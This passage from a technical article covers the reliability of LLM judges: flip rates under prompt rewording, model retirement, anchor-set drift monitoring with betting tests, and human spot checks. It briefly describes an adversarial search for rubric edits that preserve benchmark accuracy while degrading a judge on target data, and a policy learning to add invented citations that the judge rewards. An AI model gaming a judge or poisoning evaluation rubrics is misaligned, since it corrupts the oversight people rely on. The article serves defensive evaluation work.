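| Judge | Flips on a rerun | Excess flips, all rewordings | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient |
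|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The rerun column shows how many verdicts change without any rewording, which is the baseline for judging the effect of rewording. GPT-5.4 mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewording, but it changed nearly as many when the prompt stayed the same. For Claude Haiku 4.5, almost all the changes came from the new wording.

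In tests by Weng and colleagues, making the rules lenient changed far more verdicts than harmless rewording did. Lenient rules flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, and all but one of those 516 flips went from "unsafe" to "safe". Harmless rewording moved between 2.9% and 7.4% of items across the line between pass and fail, which is still enough to matter in a close comparison. These results don't really support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless edits "with comparable strength".

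GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, had no excess flips. The study still rates it "fragile", partly because 31% of its flips were on clear-cut cases under equivalent wording. But it also flips 6.3% of the time on a rerun, so those flips may be ordinary noise. Stronger judges may well be less sensitive to wording, but one model is not enough evidence to establish that.

Editing a prompt can also break the output format. Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed answers to 153 of the reworded prompts in the main analysis, about a fifth. Counting each of those as a flip would raise excess flips from 7.6% to 26.6%. A pipeline that drops unreadable verdicts without reporting them would hide the problem.

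Replacing the model changed more verdicts than rewording the rules did. Pairs of the small judges agreed on only 63% to 88% of identical items. Rewording also flipped verdicts on different items for different judges, so a list of one judge's sensitive cases is little help in predicting which cases will be sensitive for its replacement.

Testing an edit on a standard benchmark may not catch the damage. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found edited rubrics that preserved a judge's accuracy on a benchmark dataset of human preferences but made it much less accurate on a separate target dataset. In the worst case, the judge's accuracy at picking the less harmful response rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the target data. *When Rubrics Backfire*, the shorter version of the paper, reports this as a drop of up to 27.9%, but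 the figure is in percentage points.

That figure comes from a deliberate search for harmful edits, so it is a poor estimate of an ordinary edit's effect. The study also includes edits meant only to improve benchmark accuracy, and others written with no feedback on accuracy. Across four pairs of datasets, all eight of these edits slightly improved the main judge's benchmark accuracy. Its accuracy on the target data fell in seven of the eight cases, with changes ranging from +2.4 to −4.7 points. A drop of a few points is therefore a more realistic worry than one of 28, and the benchmark results did not reveal it.

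Checking a second benchmark helped in some settings, but in the worst case the full 27.9-point drop remained. Ding and colleagues also trained policies on preference pairs labelled with the harmful rubrics. On the target data, those policies won only 40% to 42% of comparisons with policies trained using the original rubrics. A team that edits its judge prompt should therefore test the edit on labelled outputs like the ones the judge will grade.

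### Pinned versions and retirement dates

A team controls its judge prompt but not a hosted model, which the provider may update without disclosing it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) made this risk widely known by reporting that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within about three months. tianpan.co's *The AI Changelog Problem* (2026) still cites the result as a warning about undisclosed updates. However, the study compared two dated releases, so a developer could request the older one by name. It also tested GPT-4's answers to questions, not its verdicts as a judge.

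Requesting one exact release of a model is called *pinning*. The alternative is an alias, a general name that the provider can point at a newer model. Google switches its "latest" aliases to a new model with every release, after two weeks' notice by email. It recommends that most production apps name a specific stable model instead. According to its documentation, stable models "usually don't change", which is not a guarantee.

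A pinned model also stops being available when its provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized variants, and possibly only two weeks for previews. GPT-5 and o3 shut down on 11 December 2026. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini shut down on 14 January 2027, three months after the announcement. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as their weak training judge and GPT-4.1 to grade medical answers, so other researchers won't be able to repeat those measurements through the standard service after that date.

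According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies when it retires them. Preview models, such as Li's original judge, are a particularly poor choice for a long-lived judge because Google guarantees only two weeks' notice for them.

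A judge's settings may not carry over to a new model either. Many teams set a judge's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 0 so that its verdicts vary less. Recent Claude models reject any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic, so a team moving to one of them has to change that setting too. Fine-tuning an OpenAI model as a judge doesn't keep it available longer, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with their base models.

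No provider can retire an open-weight judge that a team runs itself. A team that has downloaded gpt-oss-120b can keep using it for as long as it has the hardware, though it may eventually want a better judge.

### Switching with both judges side by side

A team should compare the old and new judges against human labels while both models are still available. OpenAI and Anthropic both advise testing a replacement before the old model is retired. Before the comparison, the team should record the exact model, prompt, settings and rule for interpreting the verdict, and decide what result would make it keep the old judge. Zhu similarly recommends treating a prompt edit as a migration, by trying it on a small share of the work and setting criteria for reverting it.

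The comparison begins with both judges grading the same human-labelled outputs. These should include recent outputs from the current policy, because a judge's specificity can be very different on those. Each judge should grade every output more than once, because a judge that flips 6.8% of its verdicts on a rerun would produce about 27 flips in 400 outputs even without a switch.

Next, the team compares each judge with the human labels, separately for good and bad outputs. Suppose people have labelled 200 outputs good and 200 bad:

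| | Both judges right | Only old judge right | Only new judge right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 168 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Bad outputs | 132 | 8 | 38 | 22 |

The old judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, as in the earlier examples. The new one has 0.89 and 0.85. Agreement rises from 80% to 87%, and nearly all the improvement comes from catching bad outputs. With pass/fail verdicts, exactly one judge is right about each of the 68 flips, so those flips alone determine the 7-point difference: (48 − 20)/400. (How many labels a team needs to trust such a difference is a separate question.)

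Then people read the cases where the verdict flipped, preferably without knowing which judge gave which verdict. The most important are the 20 that only the old judge got right. If the 8 bad outputs that the new judge wrongly passes all contain invented citations, a policy in training might learn to invent more of them, and a 7-point gain in agreement wouldn't make up for that. If the 12 good outputs it wrongly fails are mostly short, the new judge may be biased against short outputs. Some of the 32 cases where both judges disagree with the human label are also worth rereading, because the label may be wrong.

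If the judges give scores instead of verdicts, the team now resets the pass mark. It can try each possible mark on the labelled outputs, choose one that balances sensitivity and specificity acceptably, and check it on held-back labels. Subtracting the average shift from every score can introduce new errors, because scores for different criteria can move in opposite directions. In Li's experiment, the stricter prompt lowered helpfulness scores by 0.152 and raised verbosity scores by 0.025, so a single correction would have moved verbosity scores further from the old scale. In training, the team should also revisit length penalties, score cut-offs for preference pairs and anything else it tuned to that scale.

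Zhu advises against pooling results from different judge versions. If the team saved the old outputs, it can re-grade them with the new judge to get a consistent history. Otherwise, it should mark the date of the switch and start a new series. Re-grading preference pairs may reverse some of them, so policies trained on the old and new pairs have learned from different data. A run already in progress should finish with the judge it started with, if that model will be available for long enough.

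### A better judge that breaks the record

The new judge in that example is clearly more accurate, but adopting it would make the product look worse. When half the outputs are good, the old judge passes 60% of them and the new one passes 52%. If the team introduces a better policy on the same day, and 55% of its outputs are good, the new judge passes 55.7%. The chart would then show the pass rate falling from 60% to 55.7%, even though the share of good outputs rose from 50% to 55%.

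Re-grading the old outputs solves this, since the comparison then becomes 52% against 55.7%. If the old outputs are gone, the team can still estimate the true share of good outputs, *b*, from the pass rate and the judge's sensitivity *p* and specificity *q*:

$$b=\frac{\text{pass rate}+q-1}{p+q-1}$$

This gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 50%, for the old judge and (0.557 + 0.85 − 1)/0.74, or 55%, for the new one. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the accuracy of *p* and *q*. A specificity measured on last year's outputs may not hold for this year's policy, so the corrected figures need wide error bars.

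Keeping a less accurate judge for a while can be reasonable, for instance to finish a study in which it has already graded half the policies. But its errors may not cancel out when policies are compared, because the same judge can be too generous to one policy and too harsh on another. If the old judge misses most of a new policy's bad outputs, an unbroken chart of its scores is of little use, and the team is better off switching judges and accepting a break in the chart.

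Higher agreement also doesn't guarantee that a judge is safer to train against, as Lyu and colleagues found with their fine-tuned judge. A team can therefore reasonably use a new judge only for evaluation until people have looked closely at the bad outputs it passes.

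## Telling a changed judge from a changed policy with a fixed anchor set

A falling average score can mean that the policy's outputs have got worse or that the judge has become harsher. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups would see a large decline even if both groups wrote equally well, and might change its teaching for no reason. A school used to attributing lower scores to the judge could ignore a real decline.

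An *anchor set* helps to show whether the judge or the policy has changed. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside some outputs with their human labels, and the current judge re-grades them at intervals. Because these outputs are fixed, later changes to the policy cannot affect their scores. If live scores fall while the anchors' scores hold steady, the policy is the more likely cause. If the anchors' scores move, the judge has changed, although the policy may also have got worse.

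The anchor outputs alone are enough to detect a change in the judge, but telling whether it now agrees with people more or less also requires the human labels. An alarm doesn't necessarily mean the judge got worse, because a better judge would also score the anchors differently.

### One comparison at a known switch

If the team knows when the judge changes, it can grade the anchors once with each version. Let *d* be the average difference between the two scores, *s* the standard deviation of the differences and *m* the number of anchors. A paired t-test uses

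$$t=\frac{d}{s/\sqrt{m}}$$

In Sunkavalli's data, *s* ranged from 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. If *s* is 50, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 points. A shift of 45 points is then about four standard errors and easy to detect, but a shift of 19 is less than two.

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions and found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, required about 100 essays. A team should therefore decide the smallest shift it needs to detect before choosing the number of anchors.

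Correlation with human scores is a poor substitute for this test because subtracting 100 points from every essay's score would leave the correlation unchanged. The twelve judges' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Weighted kappa, an agreement statistic, does react to such shifts. A monitor based on it detected the 133-point drop 77% of the time with 20 essays, but couldn't show the drop's size or direction.

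*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises repeating the calibration whenever the domain, rubric, response format or model generation changes. That covers known changes, but to catch an update the provider doesn't announce, the team has to keep re-grading the anchors, which makes an ordinary test unreliable.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time if the team runs it once. Each further look at the growing data adds another chance of one. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson explained this to doctors running clinical trials. Ten looks raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to nearly 20%. Testing at the 1.07% level each time brings that chance back to 5%, but only if the researchers fix the number of looks in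 advance.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated a school trial in which the treatment had no effect. With 100 looks at the data, the false-alarm rate was 37.6%. The rate can approach 100% if the data never stop arriving, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments. A judge monitor has no natural last look, so McPherson's correction doesn't fit it well.

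After every anchor reading, Li tested whether recent gaps between judge and human scores differed from their usual level, using a 5% significance level. When nothing had changed, the test still raised an alarm in 75% of runs on chatbot answers and 67% of runs on summaries. When the judge changed partway through, the test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs on answers and 10 of 60 on summaries.

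### Betting that the judge has changed

Li's alternative treats the anchor readings as a betting game. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the judge has changed. The odds are fair if the judge hasn't changed, so a large profit is evidence that it has.

The first step is to measure the gap between judge and human. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. If the judge gives an anchor *y* and its human label is *h*, the rescaled gap is

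$$G=\frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

A value of 0.5 means the judge and the human agree, and a lower value means the judge was harsher. The baseline *G*<sub>0</sub> is the average of *G* over the whole anchor set when monitoring begins. The test measures only movement away from this baseline, so it allows for a judge that was harsher than people from the start.

At regular intervals, the current judge re-grades one anchor picked at random. For a bet that the judge has become harsher, the bettor's money is then multiplied by

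$$1+\lambda(G_0-G)$$

where *λ* is the stake, which the bettor must choose before seeing the reading. A second bettor bets on a more lenient judge, with *G*<sub>0</sub> and *G* swapped.

Suppose *G*<sub>0</sub> is 0.5, and the bettor keeps *λ* at 1 to make the arithmetic simple:

| Reading | Human label | Judge's score | *G* | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.13 |
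| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.38 |

The judge scored these anchors 0.15 below the human labels on average, and the bettor's money grew by 38%. At that rate, the money would reach 100 after about 71 readings.

A larger stake would bring the money to 100 sooner. In Li's method, the stake is roughly the average of *G*<sub>0</sub> − *G* over past readings divided by the average of its square, so it grows when the readings stay on the same side of *G*<sub>0</sub>. After these five readings, that ratio is 3.4, but the stake is limited to 2 here because a higher one could leave the bettor in debt. With a stake of 2 throughout, the money would reach 100 after about 41 readings.

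The alarm threshold depends on the number of bettors. With *K* criteria there are 2*K* of them, one for each direction on each criterion. If *α* is the chance of a false alarm that the team will accept, the alarm goes off when any bettor's money reaches

$$\frac{2K}{\alpha}$$

Li set *α* at 10%, which gives a threshold of 100 for the chatbot answers, with five criteria, and 80 for the summaries, with four.

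### Why the team can look at any time

If the judge hasn't changed, *G* averages *G*<sub>0</sub> and the multiplier averages 1, whatever the stake. The multiplier is an e-value, which *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. The bettor can raise the stake, lower it or stop playing, but can't make an average profit from fair odds.

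Suppose many such bettors each stop if they reach 100. Their average money is still at most 1. If more than 1% of them reached 100, those bettors alone would push the average above 1, so at most 1% can ever reach 100. This limit holds however long the game lasts and however often someone checks the balance. With ten bettors per judge, the chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm is at most 10%.

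An ordinary repeated test has no such limit. The team in effect keeps looking until chance produces a striking result, which the statistician Francis Anscombe called "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) warn in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that being free to stop at any time can reduce a test's power to detect real changes. In the simulated school trial, betting tests had false-alarm rates of about 2% when 5% was allowed, so they were stricter than necessary.

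### A second test on live outputs

The anchors can't show whether the policy has got worse, so Li runs a similar betting test on live outputs. A cheap judge grades all of them, and the main judge grades a random 30%. As in the prediction-powered method that Dorner and colleagues studied, the smaller sample corrects the cheap judge's errors. But here the correction comes from the main judge rather than people, so a change in the main judge affects this test too.

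The live test has a separate bettor for each criterion in each topic, and each bets that the average score has dropped more than 0.05 below its healthy level. Five criteria and six topics make 30 bettors, and the threshold is 300. When Li pooled the topics, the test never detected a mild decline in the helpfulness of creative writing, because unchanged scores on other topics diluted it.

After an alarm on live outputs, the team waits for a *guard window* of *W* outputs before attributing the alarm to a changed policy.

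| Alarm on live outputs | Alarm on anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change detected |
| No | Yes | Judge |
| Yes | Earlier, or at most *W* outputs later | Judge |
| Yes | None within *W* outputs | Policy |

If live outputs raise an alarm at output 700 and *W* is 300, an anchor alarm at output 850 makes the verdict "judge". If the anchors have raised no alarm by output 1,000, the verdict is "policy".

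The verdict is also "judge" when both have changed. A changed judge makes the live scores unreliable, so the method doesn't test whether the policy declined as well. The team has to re-validate the judge before checking the policy again.

### What the method detected

Li tested the method by simulation, using the stored scores from the earlier comparison of judges on chatbot answers and summaries. Each run was a stream of 1,200 outputs, and at output 300 the judge, the policy, both or neither changed. Li did 60 runs of each kind. The judge changes were the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash and the stricter prompt from that comparison, plus an artificial drop of 0.25 in every score.

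Detection of the model switch depended heavily on the anchors:

| Anchors | Re-graded | Detected, answers | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 per 20 outputs | 4 of 60 (7%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| 150 | 1 per 8 outputs | 37 of 60 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| 200 | 1 per 5 outputs | 60 of 60 (100%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |

With 200 anchors, the median alarm came 498 outputs (roughly 100 anchor readings) after the switch for answers and 555 outputs (roughly 111 anchor readings) after it for summaries. Li's comparison with other tests gives 97% detection for answers instead of 100%, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the switch.

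The size of the anchor set and the frequency of re-grading both change between rows of the table, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Frequency is probably the main reason for the improvement. Re-grading one anchor per 20 outputs gives 45 readings in the 900 outputs after the switch, however many anchors the team has, while one per 5 gives 180. A larger set helps mainly because it is more likely to contain the kinds of output that the new judge scores differently.

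The method never blamed the policy for the model switch in these runs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new model was mostly more lenient and the test on live outputs detects only falling scores. The stricter prompt was a harder case because it lowered most live scores, which could make the policy look worse. The next table shows how often the method, using 200 anchors, wrongly blamed the policy. It covers 120 runs per dataset, half where only the judge changed and half where both the judge and the policy changed.

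| Guard window | Wrongly blamed the policy, answers | Wrongly blamed the policy, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 outputs | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 outputs | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The stricter prompt lowered scores more on summaries than on answers, so the anchors triggered an alarm sooner for summaries, after a median of 205 outputs compared with 370. A longer guard window prevented many of the errors, and its main drawback was that the team had to wait longer before blaming the policy.

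When nothing changed, the anchors produced false alarms in only 2 of 60 runs on each dataset. A more traditional change detector, which Li calibrated on extra streams without a change, also produced few false alarms (8% and 3%), but it detected the model switch in only 8% of runs on answers and 40% on summaries.

The method was less reliable at detecting that the policy had got worse. It correctly identified the policy as the cause in 41 of 60 runs on answers and 56 of 60 on summaries, and most of the other runs on answers ended with no alarm. In other combinations of topic and criterion, detection ranged from none of the runs to all of them, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the policy is fine.

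Li estimates the running cost at about 64% of what it would cost to have the main judge grade every live output. Re-grading the anchors accounts for 20 of those 64 percentage points.

### Why too few anchors put the blame on the policy

A harsher judge lowers scores on both live outputs and anchors, so either test may detect the change first. If the live test raises an alarm first and the guard window closes before the anchor test raises one, the method wrongly attributes the drop to the policy.

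The worked example needed 71 readings to reach the threshold. That takes 355 outputs at one reading per 5 outputs, and 1,420 at one per 20, which is more than Li's entire stream contains. Meanwhile, the main judge is giving its new, lower scores to 30% of live outputs, so the live test can reach its threshold much sooner.

In the runs with the artificial 0.25 drop, using 200 anchors, one reading per 5 outputs and a guard window of 50, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in all 60 runs on answers and 55 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one reading per 20 outputs, it attributed the drop to the policy in 48 of 60 runs on answers and 58 of 60 on summaries, although only the judge had changed. A team using the smaller set would usually have investigated a policy that was working as well as before.

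Having the main judge grade more live outputs can cause more judge changes to be blamed on the policy for answers. Under the stricter prompt, with 200 anchors and a guard window of 50, the share of judge changes misattributed this way rose from 7% to 33% when the judge graded 30% of live outputs instead of 10%. The extra grading makes the team more likely to notice a real decline in the policy, but it also triggers the false alarm sooner when the judge changes. Li therefore recommends choosing the live test first, then re-grading the anchors often enough to detect a judge change before that test raises an alarm, and using a long guard window to catch most of the remaining errors.

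### Changes that an average can miss

Li's test follows the average gap, so it can miss a judge that scores some outputs higher and others lower. It also pools anchors from all topics. If a new judge scores coding answers 0.15 lower and the rest as before, and a tenth of the anchors are coding answers, the average falls by only 0.015.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found an extreme case when they replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a judge of research proposals. The new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it still wrote a different explanation for each one and could list each proposal's defects. The average score rose, which looked like leniency, but correcting the average would have been useless because the scores no longer distinguished good proposals from bad ones.

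Zhang and Yang suggest checking three things on the anchors, using about 200 judge calls. The team first checks whether scores bunch on one value or differ too little between sound and flawed outputs. It then checks whether the new judge's ranking of the anchors differs from the old judge's by more than a single judge's rankings differ when it grades them twice. After those two checks, it looks at whether the scores have simply moved up or down. Zhang and Yang chose the cut-offs after seeing much of their data, but they applied them unchanged to two later pairs of models. The diagnosis held for the one pair they followed up on a larger set of proposals.

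### Old outputs, ageing labels and leaks

Anchors taken from old outputs can misstate the size of a change in the judge, or even its direction. Zhang and Yang compared 48 anchors, a quarter of them deliberately flawed, with a larger pool of proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the pool, a difference that could have been due to chance. It was stricter on weak proposals, by 0.80, and more lenient on strong ones, by 0.43. If a team's anchors came from a weak early policy and its current policy writes much better outputs, the judge could look stricter on the anchors while scoring live outputs more leniently. Anchors can also understate a change. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool.

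Anchors also can't show that an unchanged judge fails on new outputs. Suppose a policy in training learns to add invented citations, and the judge rewards them. The judge's scores on the old anchors stay the same, while its scores on live outputs rise. A check for changed anchor scores or falling live scores therefore reports "no change detected" even though quality is getting worse. Detecting this failure requires fresh human labels on current outputs.

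The labels can go out of date as well. If a company tightens its rules on medical advice and updates the judge prompt to match, the judge's verdicts will diverge from the old labels and trigger an alarm, even though the judge is now doing what the company wants. If the company forgets to update the judge, neither the judge nor the labels change, so there is no alarm, even though both are wrong by the new standard. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically and measuring a new baseline.

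The anchors lose much of their value if they are used to train the judge or edit its prompt. Rewriting the prompt until the anchor scores look right may improve the judge on those outputs alone, and fine-tuning the judge on the anchors can have the same effect more strongly. If the anchors are public, a future judge model may already have trained on them and their labels. The team should therefore keep the anchors private and use different labelled outputs to improve the judge.

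### From simulation to a real monitor

Li's simulation was easier than real monitoring in at least one respect, because an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same stored score, which made the baseline exact. Real judges change some verdicts on a rerun, so a baseline measured only once has a small error. Given enough readings, that error could cause the betting test to raise a false alarm even if the judge hasn't changed. Grading each anchor several times at the start would reduce this error.

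The change also always came early in a short stream. After a year without a change, a bettor may have lost money on small unlucky bets, and nearly all the past readings used to set the stake would come from the old judge. At the pace of the worked example, a bettor down to 0.2 units would need about 96 readings instead of 71, and more if the stakes rose slowly.

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) avoid much of this delay by starting a new bettor at every reading and adding up the bettors' money. Their method guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms, for example 1,000 readings, but doesn't limit the chance of ever having one. At one anchor reading per 5 outputs, a 1,000-reading minimum would allow one false alarm per 5,000 outputs on average, so a team with heavy traffic would need a much higher threshold or less frequent readings.

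## Checking the judge with fresh human labels

A policy can start writing outputs that an unchanged judge gets wrong. A team can detect this with a *spot check*, in which people label a sample of the policy's current outputs and the team compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. Li's anchor test can't detect it, because the anchors are old outputs.

### Which outputs to label

The core of the sample should be random, with every current output equally likely to be included, so that agreement in the sample is an unbiased estimate of agreement over all current outputs. It's best to draw only one output per prompt, because a judge that misreads a request will probably misgrade several responses to it. If the judge's errors on responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, 100 labels on 25 prompts, with four responses each, give about as precise an estimate as 53 labels on separate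 prompts.

A team that trains on the judge's scores should label extra high-scoring outputs, because training reinforces these most and a random sample contains few of them.

Outputs with new features should also get extra labels, for instance if answers have become much longer or have started to share an opening line. Comparing outputs from two points in training will turn up many such changes. It is also useful to label outputs on which the judge disagrees with a second judge from a different model family, since one of two conflicting pass/fail verdicts must be wrong. This won't find errors that both judges make. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the same invented refusals fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

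The extra cases distort the overall agreement rate unless the team gives them less weight. Let *A<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the judge and the human match on output *i* and 0 if they don't, and let *π<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that output *i* had of entering the sample. Then

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\sum_i A_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

where both sums run over the labelled outputs. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 outputs in a week, and the team labels 100 from the top tenth of scores and 100 from the rest:

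| | Outputs | Labelled | Weight of each label | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of scores | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| The rest | 9,000 | 100 | 90 | 90 |

The raw match rate is 160/200, or 80%. The weighted estimate is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 90%, or 88%. The uneven sample slightly raises the standard error of this overall estimate, from the 2.3 points that 200 random labels would give to 2.7, but it lowers the standard error for the top tenth from about 10 points to 4.6.

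Some outputs belong to more than one group, such as one that scores high but that two judges disagree on. The simplest solution is to sort every output into exactly one group before drawing the sample. An output that someone picks by hand because it looks odd has no known chance of selection, so it can't go into the estimate. Picking outputs by hand may still be the quickest way to find a new flaw.

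### Hiding the judge's verdict

Labellers should give their own verdict before they see the judge's. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some of the workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and they accepted so many that the distribution of labels changed significantly. Treating these labels as the truth also significantly raised the models' measured performance. The suggestions didn't save time. Workers took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although part of the difference came from an extra question about the suggestions.

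Themes in a conversation are a matter of interpretation, so people may be easier to sway there than on a factual question. But *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a related problem in a more objective task, in which people corrected labels that an AI had filled in for tables of emissions. Annotators who liked AI corrected the labels less often and were less accurate. (More than half of the annotators didn't answer the survey about their attitudes.)

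Showing labellers the judge's verdict can hide a failing judge. Suppose the judge's true agreement with labellers has fallen from 85% to 75%. If labellers go along with the verdict in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, measured agreement is 87.5%, and the judge appears to have improved.

The judge's reasoning can still help settle disagreements after the first labels are in. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta checks judges that grade customer conversations with businesses' AI agents. The judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. This puts the best reviewers on the disputed cases, but if the judge and the first reviewer make the same mistake, it becomes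 the final label.

### How many labels a check needs

The number depends mostly on the smallest drop the team wants to detect. Suppose agreement was *p*<sub>0</sub> at validation and may have fallen to *p*<sub>1</sub>. The team runs a one-sided test at the 5% level, so a judge that hasn't got worse raises an alarm 5% of the time, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The number of random labels it needs is about

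$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

| Agreement falls from 85% to | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 43 |
| 75% | 91 |
| 80% | 342 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. The formula also treats the 85% as exact, although it was itself estimated from a sample. If the validation sample was the same size as the new one, detecting a drop to 75% takes about 197 labels in each.

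A gate's specificity takes more labels to check, because only the truly bad outputs count towards it. By the same formula, detecting a fall in specificity from 0.70 to 0.50 takes 35 bad outputs. If 10% of the policy's outputs are bad, the team has to label about 350 random outputs to find that many. Detecting a fall to 0.60 takes 136 bad outputs, or about 1,360 labels. Labelling only the outputs that the judge failed would find bad ones faster, but it would miss the bad ones that the judge passed.

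Rare flaws need large samples too. If 1% of outputs have a flaw, a random sample of 100 has a 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 37% chance of containing none of them. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes 299 labels, and a labeller who sees a single case may not recognize it as part of a pattern. The extra high-scoring outputs help when the judge overrates outputs with the flaw. If these make up 8% of the top-scoring tenth, for example, 100 labels from that group will almost certainly include several cases.

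A team may also want to know how good the policy is, and for that question the judge's verdicts can replace some of the labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many labels are then needed, using a method much like the prediction-powered inference described earlier. Let *N* be the number of outputs the judge grades, *n*\* the number of labels the team would need without a judge, and *ρ* the correlation between the human ratings and what the judge's scores predict. Kim's formula for equal sampling can be rearranged to give the number of human labels:

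$$n=\frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^*-\rho^2}$$

If *n*\* is 200, *ρ*² is 0.7 and the judge grades 2,000 outputs, 65 human labels are enough. Having the judge grade more outputs can't reduce the number of human labels needed below 60, the same limit Dorner and colleagues found.

Because the team chose the sampling probabilities, the estimate is unbiased, or very nearly so, even if the judge is terrible. But its precision depends on the judge, and the value of *ρ* usually comes from an earlier pilot. If *ρ*² has since dropped to 0.375, the 65 labels and 2,000 verdicts are only as informative as 102 labels alone. A team that relies on last year's correlation will therefore collect too few labels if the judge has got worse.

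Kim also recommends labelling more of the cases where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.17 to 0.86, depending on which of 21 qualities they were rating. However, uneven sampling only modestly reduces the number of labels needed. In Kim's main example, with *ρ*² at 0.8 for half of the outputs and 0.3 for the other half, the best split needs 94 labels. Kim compares this with a poor split that needs 195, but by the same formula, sampling both halves equally needs only about 101. Across all the cases in the paper, uneven sampling needed at most 12.9% fewer labels than equal sampling, so finding new problems is a better reason to use it.

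To estimate sensitivity and specificity, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten good and ten bad outputs. The error rates from the pilot then determine how to divide the remaining labels between good and bad outputs. In their running example, where sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.7 and half of the outputs are good, the best split is about 60 bad outputs for every 40 good ones. A team can't select bad outputs before anyone has labelled them, but it can get closer to that split by drawing more from the outputs the judge failed, as long as it reweights the sample.

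### Testing whether a score still means the same thing

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) presents a test called a transport audit for judges that give scores. The test starts by fitting a map *f* from the judge's score to the human label, using outputs from one policy. With pass/fail verdicts, the map has two values. In the validation table from the first section, 90 of the 120 outputs the judge passed were good, so "pass" maps to 0.75. Of the 80 it failed, 10 were good, so "fail" maps to 0.125.

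For scores on a finer scale, Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never goes down as the judge's score goes up. A second version also accounts for the response's length, because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality.

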